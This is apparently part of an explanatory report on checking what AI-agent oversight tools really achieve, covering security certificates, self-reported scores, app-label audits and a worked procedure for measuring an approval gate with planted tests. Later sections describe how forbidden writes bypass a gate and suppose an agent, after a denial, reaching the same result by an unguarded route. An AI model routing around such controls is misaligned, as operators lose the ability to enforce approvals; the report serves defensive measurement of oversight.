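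The 97% figure applies to that sample, where the detector flagged half the tools, but not to the full set, where it flagged about one in nine. If 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it passed are inconsistent, the detector missed about 380. It would then have found about 83% of the inconsistent tools, and the true rate of inconsistency would be closer to 13% than 11%. This correction is rough because it is based on only five misses, and the number of missed cases in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

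Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, also found that inaccurate descriptions are common. Of the 10,831 servers they studied, 3,449 had descriptions that were wrong about what at least one input meant. This error differs from a hidden side effect, but it supports the view that many publishers write the code first and pay little attention to the description.

None of these studies measured how often a tool with a read-only label changes something. The closest figure is the 2.8%, which covers descriptions rather than labels, and only for Python servers whose code the researchers could obtain. A publisher might leave an effect out of a tool's description but still label the tool correctly, or describe the effect and mislabel the tool.

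### From code to behaviour

In use, a tool can be safer or less safe than its code suggests. One tool in the study is described as running database queries "safely", but its code runs any command it receives and saves the changes. If the operator connects it through a read-only database account, the changes will fail, which makes the tool safer in that deployment. Similarly, a payment service may drop duplicate requests even if this isn't stated in any label.

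Comparing a tool's description with its code can also miss a mismatch. The code of "check refund" might contain only a request to the payment company's system, which then opens the claim. Hosted servers are even harder to check, because the operator usually cannot read their code and the publisher can change it at any time. By late August, according to Afsar, about half of the servers in the registry were available only in hosted form.

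To find out what a tool does, somebody has to call it and record what changes. Researchers have checked the privacy labels of phone apps in a similar way, by comparing them with the apps' network traffic. The operator of the complaints agent could call each tool labelled read-only on a test account and compare the orders, claims and balances before the call, just after it and the next morning. The result would hold only for the inputs and version tested.

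The operator can also rely less on publishers' labels by keeping its own list of tools that may run without approval and giving those tools read-only credentials. If the "check refund" tool then tries to open a claim, the payment system rejects the request.

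## What do security certificates and self-reported scores prove?

The operator of the complaints agent can call the payment company's tools on a test account and see what changes, but it cannot observe how the company guards its passwords or who can alter its software. Buyers therefore usually ask for a certificate, most often a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and vendors of oversight tools advertise both. These documents concern the vendor's organisation, whereas the operator wants to know whether a $400 refund will wait for an employee's approval.

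### What the accountant signs

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established in 2011. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant evaluates a company's controls over the customer data it handles. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the resulting report gives customers independent assurance that the controls are suitably designed and that they work.

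The company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant decides how to test each control, records the results and writes the opinion. If the company, or a supplier it has hired, also writes the tests, results and opinion, the accountant's signature adds no assurance.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, obtained one for the security controls of a single platform "as of August 1, 2025" (*System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, 2025). The report doesn't cover METR's other systems, or whether the controls worked in the weeks that followed.

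A Type 2 report covers how the controls operated over a period, usually between three months and a year. LLM Gateway, a vendor that routes companies' traffic to language models, announced its own Type 2 report by saying that the controls had worked over time, "not just on the day of the audit". The announcement is marketing, but it correctly describes how a Type 2 report differs from a Type 1 report.

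For a Type 1 report on the company that runs the complaints agent, an accountant might read the refund policy, look at the gate's settings and watch it stop one refund. For a Type 2 report, she might pick 25 large refunds from the past six months and check that each was approved. If the gate had missed 2% of large refunds at random, her sample would contain no misses about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). A sample of this size will usually expose frequent failures but not occasional ones.

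Where she gets the sample matters even more. If she samples from the gate's log, she will miss the refunds that bypassed the gate after the payment company renamed its function. To find them, she would have to start with the payment company's records and trace them back to the approvals.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls, check them and correct what goes wrong. A certification body audits whether the company does this, and TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that the audit must be independent. For a company that already has a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certification therefore mainly adds evidence about its routine for managing risk. A certificate usually lasts three years, with lighter audits in between.

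| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An independent accountant | An independent accountant | A certification body |
| What it covers | Design of the listed controls | Design and operation of the listed controls | The system for managing security risks |
| Time covered | One date | A stated period | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| What the buyer gets | A report | A report with tests and results | A certificate, with little detail |

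Vendors tend to reduce a SOC 2 report to a badge. LLM Gateway's announcement calls the product "SOC 2 Type II Compliant", but the Journal of Accountancy points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance". An accountant can issue a report that lists failed tests, so having a report doesn't mean the vendor passed them all. The vendor also decides which controls to list, so even a thorough examination of a company that sells approval gates may not show whether the gates hold any actions for approval.

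### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software for preparing these audits. In late December 2025, hundreds of its clients received an e-mail warning that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. The e-mail also alleged that the reports were fraudulent. Delve replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. It called the other claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

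An employee of one client then investigated with people at other clients and published the results anonymously in March 2026. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company supplied ready-made evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without a real examination.

The leaked material contained 575 files, which DeepDelver counts as 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 draft SOC 2 reports. A clumsy sentence about "cloud architecture including database, networking devices, virtual servers, etc." appears in 493 of the 494 drafts. The count covers particular passages, so it doesn't show that the 493 reports were identical. DeepDelver also claims more broadly that the drafts differed only in the client's signature, short company description, network diagram and organisation chart.

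Identical sentences in different companies' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of fraud. Compliance software comes with templates, so hundreds of small firms that rent servers from the same few cloud providers could use the same sentence, and it could be true of most of them.

The accountant's conclusions are harder to explain. In all 259 Type 2 drafts, the same four controls had gone untested because nothing had happened to trigger them. No client had reported a security incident, significantly changed its key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control, cybersecurity insurance, was reported as untested because there had been no cyber incidents, but checking whether a policy exists doesn't require an incident. Two of the conclusions were also missing the same word.

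Any one of these conclusions could be true of a particular client, but it is unlikely that all of them were true of all 259. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its observation period, and the companies were independent of each other, the chance that none of the 259 lost a customer would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. If each company's chance were 99%, the result would be about 7%. So some of these drafts very probably contained false statements.

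But these were drafts, and a software supplier could have put in standard wording that it expected the accountant to replace after testing. DeepDelver rejects this explanation because some drafts contained the final verdict before the client had described its company. If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the conclusions in those drafts came before the evidence, but the accountants may still have done their own tests later. Checking this would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the accountants' working papers.

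DeepDelver also describes using the product. The forms for board meetings, risk assessments and security exercises came already filled in, and the client only had to accept them. Delve's software could publish a "trust page", a public list of security measures, before the client had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's employer listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and a data-recovery exercise, but the company had done neither. If this account is accurate, it is a clear case of compliance theatre.

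This account comes from one anonymous client, though DeepDelver reports that others had the same experience. The client admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when the software gave customers false answers. Some customers accepted the report without reading it. Stricter ones asked for the penetration test or risk assessment behind it, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing sound to show them.

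### What is established about Delve

According to TechInformed, Delve denied on 20 March that it had issued fake reports. It said it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that clients can bring their own auditors. Four days later it offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests.

| Point | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A document with links to clients' draft reports was open to the public | Delve acknowledged it |
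| The same sentence appears in 493 of 494 drafts | DeepDelver's count, which anyone with the files can repeat |
| Drafts contained conclusions before clients had supplied their details | DeepDelver's reading of the drafts; Delve denies the wider claim that it fakes reports |
| Auditors signed without examining the evidence | Allegation; Delve says the auditors are independent |
| Delve is partly liable for a data breach at Mercor | Claim in a lawsuit |

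Mercor hires gig workers to train AI systems. One of the lawsuits over its breach names Delve as a defendant, according to a ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle article that appears to be a reprint of an April 2026 Business Insider article. The complaint cites the whistleblower's accusations but doesn't independently confirm them, since a complaint only starts a case. None of these items is a finding by a court, an investigator or an accountancy body.

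Accountants had a related worry. The Journal of Accountancy article does not mention Delve, but it describes software vendors that promise a report within weeks or even hours and send clients to small audit firms, some with overseas operations. A director at one large audit firm complains about reports that differ only in the client's logo. Firms like his have a commercial reason to complain, because they lose business to cheaper competitors, but they are also the most likely to recognise a bad report. The AICPA is considering a quality centre whose badge would identify good firms.

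Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, spreads the blame more widely, arguing that "we've turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise", though he has not verified the allegations himself. A buyer who never reads the report gives the seller little reason to pay for a good one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

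### LiteLLM, before and after a new audit

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers one interface to more than 100 language models, with cost tracking and budget limits. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch reported in March 2026 that Delve had handled the certification work.

On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets stored on the machine among the code's targets. PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package in a window of more than five hours might be affected. Users of its official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were not affected because that image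 did not use the compromised packages.

This kind of failure is especially awkward for an oversight tool because a gateway holds the keys to the services behind it. A company that installs one to control its agents also creates a place where many keys can be stolen at once.

It is tempting to connect the doubtful certificates with the attack, but nothing published shows that one led to the other. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in the pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes LiteLLM's software:

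- All steps shared one environment, so a compromised step could reach secrets meant for another.
- Long-lived publishing credentials sat in that environment.
- The pipeline did not fix the version of its security scanner, Trivy, so it ran a compromised one.

A careful accountant might have caught the first two, because security examinations normally cover restricting access to credentials. She would have been less likely to catch the third, because she tests the controls that the company has listed, and the company may not have listed "fix the version of every tool in the pipeline". Even if it had, a tool can already be malicious when somebody fixes its version. At best, a sound certificate would have made the March attack somewhat less likely.

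In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification again, using a different compliance software supplier and independent auditors. By early September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* had announced the new SOC 2 report, validated by an independent auditor, but it did not mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM had also rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments and begun signing its container images so that users could check their origin.

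On 21 October, that pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) traced the attack to its own systems and explained why the improvements made after March had not prevented it. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the company had accidentally exposed a file containing a master key in May. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, which an attacker used months later. The malicious version was available for about two hours. Wiz, a cloud security company, put the downloads at about 49,000.

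Nobody in these accounts disputes the second report, so the October case is better evidence of a certificate's limits than the March one. An accountant testing whether LiteLLM revokes exposed keys might have found the mistake in May, but only if the audit covered that control, the date fell within the observation period and the sample included this incident. Neither the published announcement nor a website badge gives these details, but a customer could look for them in the full report.

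The signature on the October release was also genuine. It correctly identified LiteLLM's pipeline as the source, but the attacker controlled that pipeline.

Some failures of an oversight tool are even further from what a company-wide examination covers. In March, LiteLLM also disclosed that a custom guardrail could cause plaintext keys to appear in its logs, where anyone with log access could read them. This could happen even if the guardrail screened requests as intended. A tester would have had to send a request through that kind of guardrail and then read the log to catch the problem.

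### A contractor's score of 104

Security certificates at least involve an outsider, whereas US defence contractors have for years scored themselves. The scale they use is precise enough to show how inaccurate a self-assessment can be.

The scale covers 110 security requirements published by NIST, the US standards institute. A contractor starts with 110 points and deducts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance. Scores can therefore range from −203 to 110. The contractor enters its score in a government database, where contracting officers can see it.

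In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, according to the US Justice Department's March 2025 settlement announcement. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had broken the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

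The first score meant that the company had lost six of 313 possible points, or 2%. By the consultant's count, it had lost 252, or 81%. Reasonable disagreement about how to read a few requirements can't explain a gap that large. Changes at the company between the two scores, from January 2021 to July 2022, could account for part of it. It is harder to excuse the company for leaving the higher score in place for eleven months after learning of the lower one.

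The case is weak evidence of how often contractors inflate their scores, because a whistleblower brought it and the Justice Department pursues cases it thinks it can win. It does show that neither a numerical scale nor a government database corrects a false score, and that somebody has to check the score against the contractor's systems.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's attempt to make that comparison routine. It has three levels:

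| CMMC level | Information at stake | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The government, after an outside assessment at level 2 |

The department began adding the requirement to new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly as self-assessments. Under its published schedule, the second phase starts on 10 November 2026, and contracts that need level 2 then generally require an outside assessor. Two further phases are due in 2027 and 2028. Many contractors can therefore still assess themselves, and contracts signed before the requirement began do not all change at once.

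CMMC also limits how far a good total score can hide a serious failure. At level 2, a contractor can obtain conditional status with 88 of 110 points, but almost all the missing points must come from the least important requirements, and it must close the gaps within 180 days. High scores elsewhere cannot make up for the lack of one of the most important controls. Vendors that publish a single maturity score for an oversight tool could adopt this rule fairly easily.

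The consequences of a false score depend on who relies on it. MORSECORP's score mattered legally because it was attached to government contracts. A company that spends half an hour on the Cloud Security Alliance's maturity model and gives itself a 4 isn't making a claim to anyone in particular unless it repeats the score to a customer. Microsoft at least stated that its toolkit's grades were an internal self-assessment.

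### Firms that decide the rule doesn't apply

A self-assessment can also go wrong before anyone calculates a score, when the company decides whether it has to be assessed. Under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, for example, companies make that decision privately.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law forbids employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit's central measure, the impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

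The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can override a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at a ranking and then "use their own judgement" can decide for itself that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

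In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This could mean that most employers were breaking the law, that most used no covered tool, or that many had read the definition in their own favour. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 18 reports, because nobody knows how many employers should have published one.

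The city department responsible for enforcing the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to its audit published in December 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. Rejected candidates are unlikely to know that an algorithm ranked them, let alone that nobody audited it.

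Both results need some care because the auditors called their cases potential and the companies were not a random sample of employers. But the second comparison uses the same companies and changes only who inspected them and how closely, so it is some of the best evidence here that a clean result can reflect a weak inspection.

The same decision arises with AI agents. The operator of the complaints agent may promise that a person approves every "material" action, then decide that store credit isn't material because no money leaves the bank. A $400 credit then goes out without review, while the declared level stays the same. To prevent this, the operator would have to publish which actions it counts as material, and preferably which ones it considered and left out.

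### The case for certificates

A defender of certification would answer that the audits in these cases were bad or missing, and that the remedy is better audits. This argument has considerable merit.

To prepare for an examination, a company has to describe its system in writing, name its controls and put someone in charge of them. Many small companies would otherwise never do this. An accountant at the Journal of Accountancy's roundtable of critics says companies don't want findings but value them as a chance to improve. A company gets no benefit from preparing if it adopts another firm's documents unread, which is why the allegation about pre-filled forms is so damaging.

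Written claims also give other people something specific to check or challenge. If MORSECORP had only assured the government that it took security seriously, the Justice Department would have had a much weaker case than it had with the company's reported score of 104. The drafts in the Delve affair could be checked because they contained specific statements, such as that no client had lost a customer. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, if an employer publishes nothing, a candidate or an investigator has no claim to contradict.

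The signer also takes a professional risk. Accountants answer to state boards, and under the AICPA's code they can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on their behalf. A vendor's product page carries no comparable risk for a named professional. This deterrent depends on somebody reporting bad work, and if the Delve allegations are true, hundreds of signatures went unchallenged until a spreadsheet leaked.

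I find the defence convincing for what certificates are meant to do, which is to give a buyer some assurance about how a company is run. But it doesn't support the claim that a particular agent cannot send a particular payment. Even a better SOC 2 examination of the company that makes the approval gate would not cover how a customer had set up and used the gate, which would require an assessment of the deployed agent.

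Failures are also more likely than honest certifications to become public. A leak and a dissatisfied client exposed the Delve drafts, and the MORSECORP case involved a whistleblower. According to TechInformed, the March attack on LiteLLM came to light because a bug made the malicious code crash. Companies that earn their certificates honestly and have no incidents are rarely investigated, so we cannot use these cases to estimate what share of certificates are false. We also cannot use them to determine whether certified companies have fewer security failures than similar companies without a certificate, which is what a buyer would most like to know. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies that care about security are more likely to seek a good audit.

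A buyer can still learn more from a certificate than the fact that a vendor has one. The Journal of Accountancy recommends asking who performed the examination, how they chose their samples and whether the tests fit the system. For an oversight tool, a buyer should first check whether the system description includes the part that holds or blocks actions. If it does, the test results should show how the accountant tested that part and whether anything failed. If it doesn't, the report may be sound but have no bearing on the refunds.

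## How can a protection level be worked out from observed traffic?

A certificate describes a vendor's organisation, so evidence about the refunds must come from the operator's own deployment. The operator can compare what the agent changed with what the approval gate recorded. Researchers have made similar comparisons for phone apps, whose developers also publish declarations about their own software.

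### What phone apps declare and what they send

In December 2020 Apple introduced privacy labels, standard summaries of the data an app collects and what the data is for. Developers fill in the labels themselves. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) tested the labels of 1,687 popular apps from the German App Store. They planted "honey data" on an iPhone, which consisted of 18 known items, such as a made-up device name, that they would recognise if an app sent them. They installed each app, gave it access to the phone's data, ran it for one minute without touching the screen and recorded its traffic, including encrypted traffic. They counted a violation if the traffic contained a planted value and the label did not list that kind of data.

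They found violations in 276 apps, or 16%. Of the apps tested, 641 had no label to violate, so the share among labelled apps was about 27%. The true number is probably higher, because most apps do more when somebody uses them, and the search could not recognise values that an app had disguised. A few of the 276 may not have broken any rule, because Apple treats data as collected only if the recipient keeps it longer than needed to answer the request, and traffic does not show how long that is.

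Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lalaine*, used the apps instead of only opening them. Their software tapped through each app for three minutes, recorded the traffic, and inferred both the kind of data and its purpose. They write a label as a set of pairs (d, q), where d is a kind of data and q is a purpose, and each observed transfer as a pair of the same form. This gives three kinds of mismatch:

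- The label does not mention d at all. They found this in 3,281 apps.
- The label mentions d but not this purpose, and lists a purpose for which they never saw the app send d (1,628 apps).
- The label mentions d and lists only purposes they did observe, but leaves this one out (677 apps).

An example of the second kind would be a label that says location data is used for maps when the app sends it only to advertisers. In 347 apps, developers had declared "app functionality" as the purpose of data that went to advertising.

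Xiao and colleagues found a mismatch in 3,423 (67%) of the 5,102 apps they fully tested. They had chosen apps that looked likely to have problems, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole App Store. In a random sample of 400 apps from those they had not chosen, the rate was 9.75%. Weighting each group by its size gives roughly 40% for the 366,685 apps they had collected, though the groups' rates don't quite agree with the overall figure, and about a fifth of the chosen apps would not run under test.

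They also tested Lalaine on 81 apps that they explored by hand. About 94% of the apps it flagged had a mismatch, but it missed roughly a quarter of the apps that had one, mainly because automatic tapping produced only 61% of the network traffic that a person did.

Newer studies on other devices have found similar problems. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, ran almost 5,000 Android apps and compared their behavior with their "Data Safety" declarations in Google's app store. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Apple doesn't let software operate the headset automatically, so they built a small Bluetooth device that acted as its mouse and keyboard.

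| Study | Apps tested | How the researchers ran each app | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 (iPhone) | One minute, untouched | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 (iPhone) | Three minutes of automatic tapping | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 (Android) | Automatic tapping, with and without consent | 81% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 (Vision Pro) | 20 minutes of automatic use | 58% |

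These percentages measure different things. Arkalakis and colleagues also counted data that an app read without declaring it, and they set aside several exemptions in Google's rules. Xiong and colleagues counted an app if its traffic contradicted its label, its privacy policy or a third document that Apple's reviewers use. Their study also shares an author and some of its method with Lalaine, so it is not a fully independent replication. Even so, the studies found that self-declared labels are often wrong when nobody checks them against the apps' behaviour.

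Many of the developers probably did not intend to mislead anyone. Much of the undeclared data went to the makers of ready-made components, such as advertising and analytics code, that developers had built into their apps. The operator of the complaints agent has the same difficulty with tools that other companies publish. Carelessness about one's own code also matters, since Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the discrepancies to the app's core code.

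Measurement also doesn't settle every dispute, because if a label's terms are loose, its author can contest almost any test of it. Apple reproduced the findings of Xiong and colleagues, but only ten of the 119 developers the researchers contacted replied. Two agreed to correct or refine their disclosures, and four contested the traffic analysis or how the researchers had classified the data. One argued that a token for crediting advertisements was not a "device ID".

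### A closer precedent: VPN apps

Vendors of oversight tools claim that their tools stop something. Publishers of virtual private network (VPN) apps make a claim closer to this than a privacy label, which lists what an app collects. The publishers promise to send a phone's traffic through an encrypted tunnel so that nobody on the local network can read it. A request that leaves the phone outside the tunnel is like a refund that never reaches the approval gate.

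In *MVPNalyzer*, Wang, Ortwein and colleagues (2026) tested 281 popular Android VPN apps. They connected each one by hand, visited 50 websites, and captured traffic both inside the VPN tunnel and outside it, on the phone's Wi-Fi connection. The VPN app itself could have looked up a popular site, so they normally counted a leak only if at least 90% of the visited sites' names appeared outside the tunnel. They also requested two invented web addresses for each app. No other program had any reason to look these up, so even one lookup of either address outside the tunnel was strong evidence of a leak.

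They found that 29 of the 281 apps (about 10%) leaked. Lookups of website names escaped the tunnel in 24 apps, browser traffic escaped it in six, and the tunnel was unencrypted in four. Some apps had more than one kind of leak. The 90% threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss an app that leaks browser traffic to only a few sites.

Two of their precautions carry over to agents. Before counting leaks, they removed apps whose descriptions said that they were not general-purpose VPNs, so they did not fault an app for lacking protection it had never offered. They also checked that the tunnel was still up at the end of the test, because a leak after a crash is a different fault from a leak while the app reports a working connection.

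### The procedure for an agent

Suppose the operator of the complaints agent wants to know what its gate achieved in October. The gate is supposed to block any external write that company policy forbids. An external write is a side effect in a shared system or one that belongs to someone else, such as a refund, a store credit or an e-mail to a customer. The operator can work this out in six steps.

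1. Fix the claim before looking at the data. It should name the actions, the deployment, the conditions and the period, and say what counts as forbidden, such as a refund above $50 that no employee has approved.
2. Count the external writes from records that neither the agent nor the gate produces. The payment company's ledger, the e-mail provider's delivery records and the customer database's change history would do.
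3. Match each write to a decision in the gate's log, using the order number, amount and time.
4. Separate the matched writes according to whether the gate was in enforce or observe mode when it made the decision.
5. Send planted tests, which here are harmless writes that policy forbids, and record how many the gate denies.
6. Assign the highest level whose every condition the results meet.

The second step matters most, because a gate's own log cannot include the writes that went around it. Waldrep's *Politeness vs Enforcement* describes a coding agent whose request went straight to the internet without passing through the control meant to check it, while that control's dashboards still showed compliant traffic. This is an anecdote, and Waldrep works on a competing kind of control, but the laboratory comparison by Toyoda and colleagues found the same kind of gap.

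The operator has to pair individual entries in the ledger and the log, then examine whatever remains on both sides, because comparing totals can miss writes that bypassed the gate. Both might contain 10,000 entries even though 600 refunds never reached the gate, if the gate also logged 600 requests that produced no ledger entry. One decision can also lead to several writes, as when a single logged request sends 300 e-mails or the payment company pays a refund twice. Writes that the gate denied never reach the ledger, so they belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the coverage fraction.

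For the planted tests, the operator could create a test customer with a test order and have the agent's program request a $400 refund with no approval. A second block behind the gate should catch the refund if the gate lets it through. The gate must not be able to recognise the test account, or the test will measure only how the gate treats test accounts. The tests should also include some permitted writes, because otherwise a broken gate that rejected everything would appear to work perfectly.

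### A worked example

Suppose October produced these invented results:

| Measurement | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| External writes in the outside records | 10,000 | |
| Writes that match a decision in the gate's log | 9,400 of 10,000 | Coverage, c = 94% |
| Matched writes decided in enforce mode | 8,460 of 9,400 | m = 90% |
| Planted forbidden writes denied on that route | 196 of 200 | d = 98% |

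To stop a forbidden write, the gate has to receive it, be in enforce mode and make the right decision. If forbidden writes were spread across the routes and modes in the same way as ordinary ones, the share stopped would be

p = c × m × d = 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.83

So about 83% of forbidden writes would be stopped, and about 17% would take effect. Averaging the three percentages would overstate the protection at 94%, because a write is stopped only when all three conditions hold.

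The operator also needs a scale with written conditions and should settle both before seeing the results. The thresholds below are only an illustration. A higher level means more control, and each level includes the conditions of the one below it.

| Level | Conditions | October |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Recorded | The log covers at least 90% of external writes | Met (94%) |
| 2: Partly enforced | At least 80% of matched writes in enforce mode; the gate denies at least 90% of forbidden writes on that route | Met (90% and 98%) |
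| 3: Enforced | Every write matched and in enforce mode; the gate denies at least 99% of forbidden writes | Not met |

The effective level for October is 2. If the vendor promises in its product sheet that the gate blocks all forbidden writes, the declared level is 3. Perfect scores in the planted tests would not have changed the effective level, because 600 writes had no matching decision and the gate handled another 940 in observe mode.

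The operator should then repeat the calculation for each kind of action. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 writes were refunds, and 300 of those refunds were unmatched, out of 600 unmatched writes in total. Coverage would be 40% for refunds and about 97% for everything else. The agent would not even reach level 1 for refunds, which are probably what the operator most wants to control.

### Why forbidden writes may favour the open route

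The 83% figure assumes that forbidden writes are as likely as writes in general to meet the gate in enforce mode (0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6%), which the operator has little reason to believe. If r is the actual share of forbidden writes that meet the gate in enforce mode, the share of forbidden writes stopped is r × d.

| Forbidden writes that meet the gate in enforce mode (r) | Forbidden writes stopped (r × 0.98) |
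|---|---|
| 84.6% | 83% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% |

The October figures for ordinary writes are the same in all four rows, so they don't rule out the last row, where the gate stops no forbidden writes.

Forbidden writes may well be concentrated in tools that aren't under enforcement. Operators tend to connect their oldest and best-understood tools to a gate first, and leave new or unusual ones in observe mode until they know how they behave. Mistakes are probably more common with the unusual tools.

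The agent's reaction to a denial can also shift the distribution. An agent that still has to resolve a complaint may try other ways to compensate the customer, and any that succeeds will be one the gate does not block. This can happen without any intention to avoid oversight. Suppose the agent attempts 100 forbidden writes, distributed like ordinary writes, and the gate denies 83. If the agent then achieves the same result by an open route in a quarter of the denied cases, the gate has prevented about 62. If it always finds an open route, the gate has prevented none, even though its log contains 83 correct denials.

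The operator can replace some of this guesswork with a direct count by checking the writes in the outside records against the refund policy. Suppose it finds 32 forbidden writes that took effect in October, by whatever route, and the gate's log contains 68 genuine denials, leaving out the planted tests. The gate then stopped 68 of 100 forbidden writes. This is a better estimate than 83% because it doesn't assume anything about how forbidden writes were spread. The operator should count cases instead of attempts, since an agent that asks ten times for the same refund produces ten denials. A denied refund that later reached the customer as store credit counts as a failure.

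Direct counting works only if somebody can recognise a forbidden write from the records. A $400 refund without an approval is easy to spot, but somebody has to read an e-mail to notice that it gives one customer another customer's address. Without such a count, the results show only that the gate denied 98% of the planted writes it received in enforce mode, and that 1,540 of October's 10,000 external writes were outside enforcement. The operator can then work on reducing the 1,540. Only complete mediation in enforce mode makes r equal to 1 whatever the agent does.

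### How many planted tests are enough?

Even for writes that do reach the gate, a test result is only an estimate. If the gate wrongly allows a share q of forbidden writes, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 200 tests, the gate could still miss up to about 1.5% of the forbidden writes it receives. If the agent attempted 1,000 forbidden writes a year, up to about 15 could get through. To support a claim that the gate stops 99.9% of the forbidden writes it receives, the operator needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the operator needs about 4,750 tests in total.

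In October the gate failed four of 200 tests, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 4.5%. That puts the lower bound for d at 95.5%, which still meets the 90% condition for level 2. Using this bound instead of 98% lowers the overall figure from 83% to 81%. This change is small compared with the effect of r, so the operator would learn more by tracing the 600 unmatched writes than by planting another 1,000 tests on a route that already works.

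The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the forbidden writes in the claim. Sending the same $400 refund 3,000 times to software that applies a fixed rule counts as one test. The operator should vary the amount, wording, tool and time of day, and ideally draw the cases at random from a written description of what the policy forbids. The count must restart after a change that could affect the gate's decisions, such as a new version or a renamed payment function.

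Running 3,000 tests on an automatic gate may take an afternoon. On a gate that relies on human approval, the same tests would take a reviewer 15 working days at 200 requests a day, and she would have to make no mistakes. Claims of 99.9% are therefore practically impossible to support for human approval, however good the reviewer is.

### A log with no denials

A gate's log may contain no denials for a month because the agent proposed nothing forbidden, and operators sometimes cite such a log as good news. The log would look the same if a rule did not match the refund tool's new name, if forbidden writes took another route, or if the gate failed to record its denials. In observe mode, the log would also contain no denials, though it should contain warnings.

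Whether a month with no denials is suspicious depends on how often the agent proposes forbidden writes. If the rate were one in 1,000, October's roughly 8,460 enforced writes should have included about eight forbidden ones, and a working gate would almost certainly have denied some. If it were one in 100,000, a working gate would have nothing to deny in about 92% of months. The operator usually doesn't know this rate and has to estimate it mainly from the log.

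Planted tests remove much of the ambiguity, because the operator knows that forbidden writes occurred. The way a test fails also helps to locate the fault:

| What happens to the planted write | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| It takes effect, with no entry in the log | It did not pass through the gate, or logging failed |
| The log records a violation, but the write takes effect | Observe mode, or a denial that nothing carried out |
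| The log records it as allowed | A missing or faulty rule |
| It does not take effect, with no entry in the log | The gate does not log denials, or something else stopped the write |

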